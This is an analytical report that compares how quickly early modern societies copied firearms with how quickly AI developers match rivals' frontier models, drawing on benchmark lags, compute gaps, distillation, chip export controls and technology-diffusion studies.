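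Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days later, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

A model seven months ahead of the trend can have a smaller lead over a rival's model. On the central estimates, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November and GPT-5.5's in late July, so OpenAI was about three and a half months behind when it released GPT-5.5. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and the gap could be much smaller or larger.

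The date when a rival caught up depends on which version of a model is compared. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview that some testers had used, so some people concluded that Anthropic had no real lead. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

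OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview with GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced it. On ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview 74.2%, according to OpenAI's launch figures, which the security company Penligent reproduces. The test has 41 flaws, each worth about 2.4 points, so the 0.7-point difference is negligible. But this is one benchmark, and OpenAI chose to publish it. A month before GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78%, so OpenAI was still behind Anthropic.

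The match came after three months, much sooner than the seven-month figure might suggest, probably in part because the whole frontier was speeding up. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend.

Commentators disagree about how unusual Anthropic's progress was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made at least half a year of normal progress in general ability in two months, and that this could be the start of a faster trend. *Claude Mythos #3* finds no break in the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger. If size was the main reason for the jump, a rival with enough chips could catch up without discovering anything new. GPT-5.6 Sol's quick arrival fits this explanation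 but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic's lead was also less clear in finding new flaws than in exploiting known ones. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise probably came from a surge in spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. In curl, heavily checked software that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Rivals may have had little to catch up on in finding new flaws.

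### Two companies, the same result

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with models they had not released. According to this long-standing hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic also posted one, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

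The first date is that of a discovery and the second that of a release, so the ten days between them don't measure a lag. OpenAI's model may have found its own refutation before or after 16 October. If Anthropic's date is right, its model could not have worked from OpenAI's paper. A rumour might have encouraged Anthropic to try the problem, but it would not have supplied the algorithm.

This looks like parallel invention, where two parties reach the same result independently, partly because they build on the same earlier work. For that reason, Cottier's study of GPT-3 treats parallel invention separately from copying. Researchers also copied the work once it was public. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that they had posted simpler proofs within days.

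The second case is harder to interpret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, again while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. Outsiders also can't tell from the shared announcement date how far apart the discoveries were.

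Parallel invention threatens a developer's lead more than fast copying does, because secrecy can slow a rival that needs to see the original but does little against one whose own model is about to find the same thing. The refutations show that OpenAI and Anthropic were close on at least one very hard problem, but not how quickly a weaker developer could have followed.

We also cannot infer the typical lag between unreleased models from two coincidences. People notice when two companies announce the same discovery, but a company has little reason to announce that its model tried and failed to solve a problem its rival had solved.

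## What made copying fast or slow, for guns and for models?

Societies learned to make new guns fastest when they already had skilled metalworkers and found someone to teach them the missing steps. Guns came into wide use where several sellers competed or where rulers could pay workshops to make them. For AI models, the greatest obstacle to copying is a lack of computing power. Ideas reach other developers within months, but many followers have a tenth of the leaders' computing power or less.

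### Money, organisation, war and trade

Horowitz (2010), a political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, while nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. He expects armies to resist change if they define their task narrowly, spend little on experiments, or have gone a long time without losing a major war or seeing a change of regime.

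A single arquebus was cheap enough for a minor lord to buy, so the theory predicts fast adoption except where guns threatened an established way of fighting. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* objects that the theory neglects how badly a state wants a weapon, citing North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite its poverty. The reviewer also sees a risk of circular reasoning, because organisational capacity is hard to observe and analysts may infer it from the success it is supposed to explain. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, dispute using an organisation's age to measure its rigidity and prefer size, at least for terrorist groups.

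The economic historian Philip Hoffman, who compared Europe's wars with China's, asks why Europeans improved gunpowder weapons more than anyone else. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* he treats war as a tournament in which rulers learn about weapons by fighting with them. The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, lists Hoffman's four conditions: frequent war, heavy spending on it, the use of gunpowder in particular, and few barriers to new technology.

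In a simple model of war, rulers learn to use guns faster when they are evenly matched. Two rulers fight over a prize worth P, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total forces. If both pay the same price for their forces, each does best by spending P/4, so together they spend P/2. If one ruler has to pay three times as much for the same forces, the two together field only half as many. Smaller forces give both rulers less experience with guns, so both learn more slowly. If this is right, societies should keep improving their weapons only while they have similar, gun-armed enemies.

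Historians of the gun trade focus more on suppliers. Silverman describes how Native American nations bought from several sources so they could still get munitions if they went to war with one supplier. Some powerful nations received so many gifts of munitions and repairs that they hardly had to pay for either. The blogger JimC (2022), in *Firearms Of The Frontier Partisans*, points out that during King Philip's War the Wabanaki in Maine had a steady supply of guns through the French, unlike the Wampanoags further south, and that the war in Maine ended very differently. The comparison is rough, because English settlement was also thinner in Maine.

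Sellers had good reason to ignore bans. According to the notes to *Firearms and warfare on the Gold and Slave Coasts*, 200 muskets that cost £130 at source in 1787 sold for £300 on the Guinea coast. If competition among sellers drives the spread of guns, they should spread quickly wherever buyers can choose between suppliers, but local smiths should have little reason to make them.

### How the explanations fit the five cases

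| Society | Money and organisation | Repeated war and spending | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fits: daimyo were already building large infantry armies | Fits: civil war spread guns, and peace ended the pressure to improve them | Poor fit: smiths began copying when very few guns were on sale |
| Ottoman Empire | Fits: a rich state armed a paid corps, which later resisted reform | Fits: Hungarian and Habsburg armies forced changes | Poor fit: the state made most of its own guns |
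| Ming China | Fits: Qi Jiguang's new recruits used the arquebus, while northern soldiers resisted it | Partly: pirates and Manchus prompted copying, but long wars with nomads had not kept Chinese guns ahead | Poor fit: state arsenals supplied the army |
| West Africa | Partly: it helps explain why cavalry states waited, but not why Benin did | Partly: war increased demand for guns but rarely led to local production | Fits: wide use on the coast followed Dutch and English competition |
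| Native North America | Fits: flintlocks suited existing ambush tactics | Partly: war increased demand for guns but did not lead to local production | Fits: rival colonies undermined one another's bans |

These entries are weaker support for Horowitz's theory than they look, because it is easy to find a fit when the outcome is already known. The Ming contrast is the best test because the gun, the government and the commander were the same, while the soldiers differed. But the northerners also had a practical complaint, because the wind blew away their priming powder.

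Horowitz's explanation is most useful for understanding how guns came into wide use, and Hoffman's for understanding whether a society went on improving them. Neither explains much about the first local copy, which depended on craft skills and often on a person who already knew the method. Yaita needed a foreign blacksmith to close his barrels, the Ottomans hired Christian founders, and the Ming recruited men who had lived among the Portuguese. Samori Touré sent gunsmiths to learn at a French armoury.

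Competition among sellers spread guns on the Gold Coast and in North America but discouraged people there from making their own. A ban on sales can slow adoption for years but also encourage the buyer to build its own industry, as Samori did.

### What the theories predict for AI

Horowitz applied his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected military uses of AI to spread quickly if they grew out of commercial products, because companies in many countries copy one another for profit. He expected AI to spread slowly, and the leaders to keep their advantage longer, if only the richest companies and countries could afford the necessary computing power.

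Frontier models are commercial and extremely expensive, which helps explain why only a handful of companies come close to the frontier, and why those that do can catch up within months. However, Horowitz was writing about armies adopting narrow systems built for particular tasks, and a company can match a rival's model without reorganising an army.

AI developers also resemble Hoffman's rulers in some ways. They face close rivals, spend heavily and learn from each model they build. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But AI developers can also learn a good deal from models they did not pay to build, because leaders publish some of their methods and sell access to their models.

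### What a follower needs to match a frontier model

Many of the basic methods are public. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that AI ideas now cross borders within months or even weeks. He notes that one large archive of research papers received about 12,500 AI submissions in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. His main examples of published ideas are the transformer (the design behind most language models), training from human feedback, and having a model reason step by step. All three date from 2022 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how open the field used to be than of what leading companies publish now.

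Sometimes a follower needs little more than proof that something can be done. Anson Ho gives an example in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an Epoch AI newsletter from April 2026. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Ho estimates that the team used about half as much compute.

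OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, also had several imitators within months. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, a well-staffed company with plenty of compute worked out the method very quickly, though turning it into a finished model would have taken longer.

Experienced staff can shorten this work, and the leaders pay more for them. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is still about twofold after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. But Chinese developers no longer depend on people who trained abroad. Dotterrer cites an analysis of the roughly 200 people named on DeepSeek's R1 paper, which found that almost half had studied only in China. He also cites figures showing that China's share of top AI researchers rose from 11% in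 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. DeepSeek could hire most of its experts at home, while a Ming commander who wanted Portuguese guns had to find defectors.

A lack of ordinary training data does not seem to have held open-weight developers back. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that their training data per active parameter had grown about threefold a year since 2022. Good practice tasks may be harder to obtain. Models usually need to attempt many problems and learn from automatic scoring to reason well, so a follower must build or buy suitable problems and a system for running them.

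### Can followers make up for having less compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Individual models can also differ widely in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, while Ho's figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative, since Ho assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little compute.

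Besides final training runs, developers pay for compute to find out which ideas work. Ho reports that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training. They would need fewer experiments if they could copy the leaders' methods. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing.

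Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. The evidence is weak, because the apparent compute savings vary enormously between tests, and distilled models may do worse on tasks outside those tests. Nobody can yet say confidently how many months distillation takes off the lag.

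General progress helps followers too, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. A simple formula gives the time a follower would need to afford the equivalent of the leader's training run:

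months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in follower's compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

A follower with a tenth of the compute used for a frontier model would need about 25 months to match it if efficiency triples every year and the follower adds no computers. If the follower also triples its compute every year, it would need about 13 months. If distillation and other shortcuts also cut the initial gap from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, it would need about 7 months, which is within the range of most estimates of the lag for open-weight models. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the growth in the follower's compute and the size of the shortcut are both assumptions. But a large gap in compute is at least compatible with a lag of months.

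Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, though he stresses how limited his evidence is. Dotterrer is more impressed by how freely ideas spread, but he also thinks the advantage goes to whoever has the computers and engineers to use those ideas. The two disagree mainly over how long the United States can keep its lead in compute.

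### Do chip export controls work better than gun bans?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained restricted, but this was still a major concession. Dotterrer notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters then relied mainly on chips of the same generation as the H200.

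Ho still thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services. He is much less certain about the longer term.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can delay rivals but no longer determine who leads in AI. One piece of evidence is that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But downloads measure how widely people use or try a model, and a popular model may still be months behind the frontier. The controls' effect on this lag is hard to estimate because most measurements of the lag date from after the controls began.

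Bans on gun sales failed in North America because buyers could turn to rival colonies, while the Portuguese ban in West Africa worked better as long as Portugal dominated the trade. Advanced chips are closer to the Portuguese case, since American companies dominate their design. But a government can also relax its own ban, as the December 2025 decision shows. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own chips, and if China learns to make enough good ones, the controls will lose much of their force.

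### Having a model and being able to supply it

A company that matches a rival's model on tests may still lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants to use its own, much as a people with plenty of guns could have too little powder. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

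Moonshot's plan to publish the weights offered a way around the shortage. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, expected outside companies such as Databricks to run Kimi K3 on their own computers. More people could then use it without Moonshot buying more chips, although Moonshot would have to share the business with those companies. Chan thinks limited compute makes open release more attractive to Chinese developers, but isn't the whole explanation.

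Computing capacity is short elsewhere too. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an estimate that the world's capacity to run models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A follower with little compute of its own may therefore struggle to rent more, even if the law allows it.

### Shared causes and differences

Existing skills and people who knew the method helped both gunmakers and AI developers copy quickly, and competition gave them a reason to hurry. Both also depended on physical supplies that others could withhold, such as gunpowder or chips, and a buyer with several suppliers was harder to cut off.

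Distance and military organisation mattered much more for guns than for models. A new weapon could take decades to reach a society, and it then had to suit the army's tactics and the status of its soldiers.

Other causes exist only for AI. Anyone with an open-weight model can copy it exactly, while each copy of an arquebus required another barrel and lock. Models can also help produce other models. Followers can train on a leader's answers, and leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 Ho thought the research speedup was still modest, but that within a few years it could widen the leaders' advantage even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

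## Can years for guns be set beside months for models, and what follows about AI leads?

Years for guns can be compared with months for models only if both lags end with the same kind of event. The best match is between the first local copy of a gun and the first rival model that scores as high as the leader's. Japanese smiths copied the gun in one to two years, while AI developers usually match the leader's score in less than ten months. But frontier models go out of date within months, so a follower may match a model that the leader has already replaced. The history of guns is a reason to expect skilled and motivated rivals to catch up with a given capability, but it is poor evidence of how long they will take or whether the leader will still be ahead when they do.

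### All the lags together

The gun lags below are in years from contact, and "at least" means the event had not happened when the count ended. For AI, the first-copy column shows how long another developer took to release a model that matched or beat the original's score.

| Society and gun | Contact | First use | First local copy | Wide use | Mass production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, arquebus | 1542–1543 | 6–20 | 1–2 | 20–32 | 10–32 |
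| Ottomans, cannon | 1378–1386 | 0–45 | Up to 75 | 54–75 | 67–148 |
| Ottomans, handguns | 1396–1442 | 0–54 | Unknown | 8–118 | Up to 197 |
| Ming, *folangji* | 1517 | 4–5 | 4–6 | 11–54 | 11 |
| Ming, arquebus | 1513–1548 | 0–35 | 0–35 | 12–58 | 10–45 |
| Ming, red barbarian cannon | 1601–1604 | 22–25 | 15–19 | 22–31 | 28–42 |
| Gold and Slave Coasts | By 1472 | 30–130 | At least 328 | 220–260 | At least 328 |
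| Benin | 1485–1486 | 115–270 | At least 339 | 290–315 | At least 411 |
| Samori Touré, breech-loaders | 1881–1885 | 2–11 | Up to 11 | 6–11 | 7–17 |
| Haudenosaunee | 1609 | 26–31 | At least 174 | 32–40 | At least 174 |
| Southern New England | By 1620 | 8–17 | At least 56 | 17–55 | At least 56 |
| Powhatans | 1607 | 11–15 | At least 39 | Unknown | At least 39 |
| Chickasaws | By 1686 | 0–16 | At least 151 | Up to 16 | At least 151 |
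| Closed AI models, matched by another closed developer | Release day | Same day | About 3 months (median) | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Closed AI models, matched by open-weight models | Release day | Same day | 2–10 months | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The AI rows are mostly empty because researchers have concentrated on one event. Mass production has no close equivalent in AI, since a developer that has trained a model can copy its weights at almost no cost. The developer may still lack enough computers to serve its customers, as Moonshot found in July 2026.

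The timescales for guns and AI models also overlap. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3, and Anthropic took almost a year to beat GPT-4. Both lags are about as long as the one to two years that Japanese smiths needed to copy the arquebus. The timescales differ most in the slowest cases, since some societies went for centuries without making a gun.

### Makers and buyers

A company that trains its own model to equal a rival's is doing roughly what the smiths of Tanegashima did when they copied Portuguese guns. Ming China is a closer match, because its arsenals were already making guns when better foreign designs arrived, just as DeepSeek and Google were already training models when OpenAI released o1. For such companies, the relevant comparison is the time between a foreign gun's arrival and the first local copy.

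West African and Native North American gun owners are like people who use a model that somebody else trained. Someone who rents a closed model depends on the seller even more than the Mohawks depended on Fort Orange, and someone who downloads an open-weight model still has to wait for another developer to produce a better one. The 220–260 years that guns took to come into wide use on the Gold Coast are therefore irrelevant to how soon Moonshot can match Anthropic.

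The firearms cases are more relevant to how unevenly people use AI once they can get it. The working paper *How do new technologies diffuse* finds that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively (53%) as advanced economies do. A country could get the best models on release day and still make little use of them, as Benin did with Dutch guns around 1700.

Samori Touré bought foreign rifles until his supply was in danger, and then his smiths copied them. A government that worries about losing access to foreign models or chips has a similar reason to pay for its own, although training a frontier model takes far more money than equipping 400 blacksmiths.

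### Averages that leave out the slowest cases

The lag to mass production looks much shorter if we count only the societies that got there. Take one gun for each of ten peoples, using the Ottomans' cannon (because the start of their handgun production is so uncertain) and the Ming arquebus. Four of the ten reached mass production. The midpoints of their ranges are 12 years for Samori, 21 for Japan, 27.5 for the Ming and 107.5 for the Ottomans:

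(12 + 21 + 27.5 + 107.5) ÷ 4 = 42 years

The other six never got there, and their minimum lags add up to 1,159 years. Including them gives:

(168 + 1,159) ÷ 10 ≈ 133 years

So the average is at least three times as long as the successful cases suggest. The 133 years is a minimum, because it treats each of the six as having started mass production when the count stopped.

The Kaplan–Meier method handles unfinished cases better, because it counts each society only for as long as we can observe it. Three of the ten societies (30%) reached mass production within 28 years. The Powhatans and the peoples of southern New England then drop out of the count, at 39 and 56 years. Of the five that remain, one, the Ottomans, reached mass production at about 108 years. One-fifth of the remaining 70% is 14%, so the method estimates that 44% of societies would reach mass production within 108 years.

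That figure is probably too high. The method assumes that peoples who dropped out had the same prospects as those who stayed, but the Powhatans had no ironworking tradition and were losing their land. With only ten cases, one more or fewer would also change the result noticeably.

Unmatched AI models cause the same bias. On the index that Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5 set a new high on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 set another on 1 September. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached both levels on 4 November. If no other open-weight model had reached Fable 5's level before then, the two lags were 148 and 64 days, an average of 106. Claude Fable 5.2 was still ahead of every open-weight model on 3 December. An average of finished lags leaves out that lead, so it would stay at 106 days for as long as the lead lasted.

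An average can also hide gaps in hard skills. In government tests, for example, Kimi K3 never gained full control by exploiting a browser flaw. The full lag on that skill can't be measured until an open-weight model does so.

### How long does a copied design stay current?

A delay of ten years matters little if the gun remains standard for a century. We can allow for this by dividing each lag by the time that passed before something better replaced the design:

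scaled lag = lag ÷ time until the design was superseded

A result below 100% means the follower caught up while the design was still current, and a result above 100% means the leader had already moved to a newer one. The figures below are this report's own rough calculations, not published results.

Japan's lags to first use, wide use and mass production of firearms all fall between 6 and 32 years. Flintlocks spread through European armies in the second half of the seventeenth century and became their main firearm around 1700, about 157 years after the arquebus reached Tanegashima. Dividing Japan's lags by those 157 years gives a scaled lag of 4–20%. For AI, open-weight models typically lag by four months (122 days), and a model on Epoch AI's index typically leads for about seven weeks (49 days), which gives a scaled lag of about 250%. By this measure, open-weight developers are much further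 behind than Japan was.

| Case | Lag | Time until superseded | Scaled lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first copy | 1–2 years | 157 years, to the flintlock in Europe | About 1% |
| Japan, first use to mass production | 6–32 years | 157 years, to the flintlock in Europe | 4–20% |
| Japan, first use to mass production | 6–32 years | 311 years, to the end of the matchlock's monopoly in Japan | 2–10% |
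| Ming *folangji*, first copy | 4–6 years | 84–87 years, to the red barbarian cannon | 5–7% |
| Gold and Slave Coasts, wide use | 220–260 years | 228 years, to the flintlock in Europe | 96–114% |
| Open-weight models | 4 months | 7 weeks, the median time a model leads | 250% |
| Open-weight models | 4 months | 84 days, from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 145% |
| Open-weight models | 4 months | 14 months, from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

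The last row gives a very different result. The flintlock was a new kind of gun, and gunsmiths had improved the matchlock many times before the flintlock replaced it. Fable 5.1 was an improved version of Fable 5, so a fairer equivalent of the flintlock may be a new kind of model. SemiAnalysis dates one such change to o1-preview in September 2024 and the next to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If those 14 months are the design's lifetime, a four-month lag is 28% of it, not far above Japan's upper figure of 20%.

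The choice of lag matters too. Open-weight lags of 2 to 10 months equal 70–620% of the time between new designs if each new record counts as a new design, but only 14–70% if a new design must be a new kind of model.

The starting date is also a problem, because the matchlock had existed for decades before Japan saw one. If we date the matchlock to 1475, which is only a guess within the fifteenth century, Japanese smiths made their first copies about 70 years later, or about 31% of the way through the 225 years before the flintlock took over. Counting from contact is better for judging the smiths' skill, but counting from invention is closer to how researchers measure AI lags.

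The scaled comparison can't settle whether guns or models spread faster, but it shows that a lag of a few months isn't necessarily short. Someone who needs the newest model for hacking or research may care about every release, while a user who wants a competent assistant can wait for the next open-weight model and lose little.

Kokotajlo used a similar idea in his argument about takeovers. He thought that for most of history a 30-year technological lead was not enough to dominate the world, but that it probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If faster progress makes a shorter lead equally valuable, he reasoned, then 0.3 to 3 years might be enough once AI speeds up progress. He calls this a "plausible conjecture", and it depends on how much the leader can do with each year of progress, which we cannot learn from adoption dates.

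### Has everything simply started to spread faster?

AI developers may copy one another quickly because all technology now spreads quickly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. The version published in 2010 gives an average of 45 years.

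Newer technologies spread much faster. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter, and this pace was almost the same before and after 1950. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. *How do new technologies diffuse* uses newer data and also finds that average lags fell, from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

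Even so, the trend does not predict lags of a few months. If the average lag was 15 years for a technology invented in 2000 and kept falling by 4.3 years a decade, a technology invented in 2025 would have a lag of about four years, or roughly 50 months. The same line reaches zero in about 2035, so the trend can't continue for long, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge.

The era also does not explain why the gun cases differ. Japan and Benin encountered Portuguese guns within about sixty years of each other, yet Japan copied them in one to two years, while Benin's smiths still could not make a gun lock in 1825. Japan did not always adopt technology faster in later periods. Comin and Hobijn estimate that it adopted steam and motor ships in 1901, 113 years after the first American steamboat patent.

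Comin and Hobijn inferred that date from the shape of Japan's usage figures, so it doesn't mark the country's first steamship. Use of a technology usually grows quickly after it arrives and then settles into a steadier trend, so growth that is still steep suggests a late arrival. The method fits Japan's merchant fleet badly, largely because the Second World War destroyed most of it. But it is safe to say that Japan was slow to take up steam, after more than two centuries in which its rulers had restricted foreign contact.

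Comin and Hobijn's averages may also be too short. They excluded 394 of their 1,278 estimates as implausible, many because the data were noisy or began long after adoption. They warn that the missing cases probably include technologies that spread slowly in poor countries. Leaving out societies that never made guns creates a similar problem.

More importantly, these studies describe typical countries, while AI lags describe the leaders' closest competitors. A closer comparison to AI is the table of twentieth-century technology races in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014) summarises the table in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to that part of the book, saying that in some historical examples the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

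Some of the best-known races fit that range. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the United States. The United States launched a satellite in January 1958, less than four months after the Soviet Sputnik. In 1961 it sent a person into space 23 days after the Soviet Union did, but it did not put one into orbit until ten months after the Soviet flight. The length of the gap therefore depends on what counts as catching up, as it does for AI models.

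Rivals were therefore matching each other within months long before modern AI. They had large budgets and their own programmes under way when the other side succeeded, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do now. The gun table has no such pair of rivals. A fair equivalent would be the time France or England took to match a new Spanish gun, but most of the five societies in the table were much further from the source. Part of the contrast between years and months comes from comparing distant outsiders with close competitors.

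### Why rivals might keep catching up

In the gun cases, societies with skilled metalworkers and a strong reason to make their own guns generally succeeded, as Japanese smiths, Ottoman foundries, Ming arsenals and Samori's blacksmiths did, though most had outside help. West African smiths had much of the skill, but cheap imports gave them little reason to compete. Today's leading AI developers have the skill and a very strong commercial motive, so on this evidence we should expect them to match most new capabilities.

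Explaining adoption by motive risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to say that a society had a strong enough motive once we know it built the guns. AI offers a cleaner test because we can identify the motivated competitors in advance. By mid-August, rival companies had matched ten of the eleven closed models that set records in 2025 and 2026.

In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that a small group with a new technology normally still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. The group also earns more by selling the technology widely than by keeping it, which helps the technology spread. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump possible but unlikely.

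AI companies' budgets have grown since 2014. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion. Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure is about $40 billion a year, so reaching that total would take a 250-fold increase. That is still enormous, but the leading companies are no longer small groups in Christiano's sense. His argument is also about outcompeting the whole world, and a company could keep a valuable lead over its rivals without doing that.

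Inventors can lose a lead even if nobody copies them exactly. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz describes how Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first thought of its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. An AI company could likewise have the best model and lose to a rival that found a better use for a slightly weaker one, which a comparison of release dates and test scores would not show.

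### How far can five cases take us?

Five societies are a small sample, and they are not independent. Portuguese traders supplied or inspired guns in Japan, China and West Africa, and Ming China also encountered the arquebus through Ottoman and Japanese contacts. The sample favours places that traded with Europeans and where locals or visitors left written records, so five other societies could easily show a different pattern.

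Kokotajlo answered a similar objection to his conquest stories in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He argued that three spectacular successes from one small region in one period were unlikely to be a coincidence. He added that he had known only about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted a similar story elsewhere, and then found Albuquerque. That is a sensible check, but it wouldn't reveal expeditions that failed and left little trace.

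The gun cases are less open to the charge of cherry-picking because they include long delays and societies that never made a gun. They can show that catching up is not inevitable, but they cannot give a reliable probability of it. The larger studies by economists don't give one either, because they measure when countries use a technology rather than when rivals can make something as good.

### A leader that keeps moving

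A rival that matches one AI model is still behind if the leader has a better one by then. Early modern societies that copied one gun quickly did not always keep up with later ones. The Ming copied the *folangji* within about six years but later had to learn to make the long European cannon. Japan copied the arquebus even faster, then went without flintlocks for two centuries.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a follower four months behind is about 4.7 points behind. If progress became ten times faster, the same four-month lag would amount to about 47 points.

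| What stays the same | Lag | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months | 4.7 points |
| Ten times the pace, same lag in time | 4 months | 47 points |
| Ten times the pace, same difference in score | 12 days | 4.7 points |

According to Kokotajlo's review, whether the leader keeps its advantage in time depends on how much developers keep secret. If every developer keeps all its discoveries to itself, the followers go through the same acceleration later, like cars joining a motorway one after another. The time between the cars stays the same while the distance grows. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries speed up every developer equally, and the leader's advantage in time shrinks sharply.

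Shared progress therefore helps followers advance too, which answers the objection that leaders keep advancing. This answer is weaker if leaders publish less or if most progress starts to come from inside one company. Kokotajlo guessed, without data for the figure, that a company responsible for 30% of the important research at the start of a rapid acceleration lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

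Unreleased models add to the uncertainty, since a leader that holds its models back longer than its rivals do is further ahead than public release dates suggest. But rivals have private models too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both used theirs to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This suggests that those two companies are close to each other, but it isn't evidence that developers with much less computing power are keeping up.

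Gun makers could hide a design too, but an army couldn't use a weapon in battle without showing it to its enemies. An AI company can use a private model for months to write software or do research without letting a competitor test it.

### Could AI lengthen its own developer's lead?

An AI model can help its developer build the next one, whereas owning an arquebus did not make a smith better at inventing the flintlock. If the leader has the best model for this work, it may improve faster than its followers, and its lead could grow in both time and ability.

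Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this effect could become very large. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Software could improve without new factories, so progress could become much faster.

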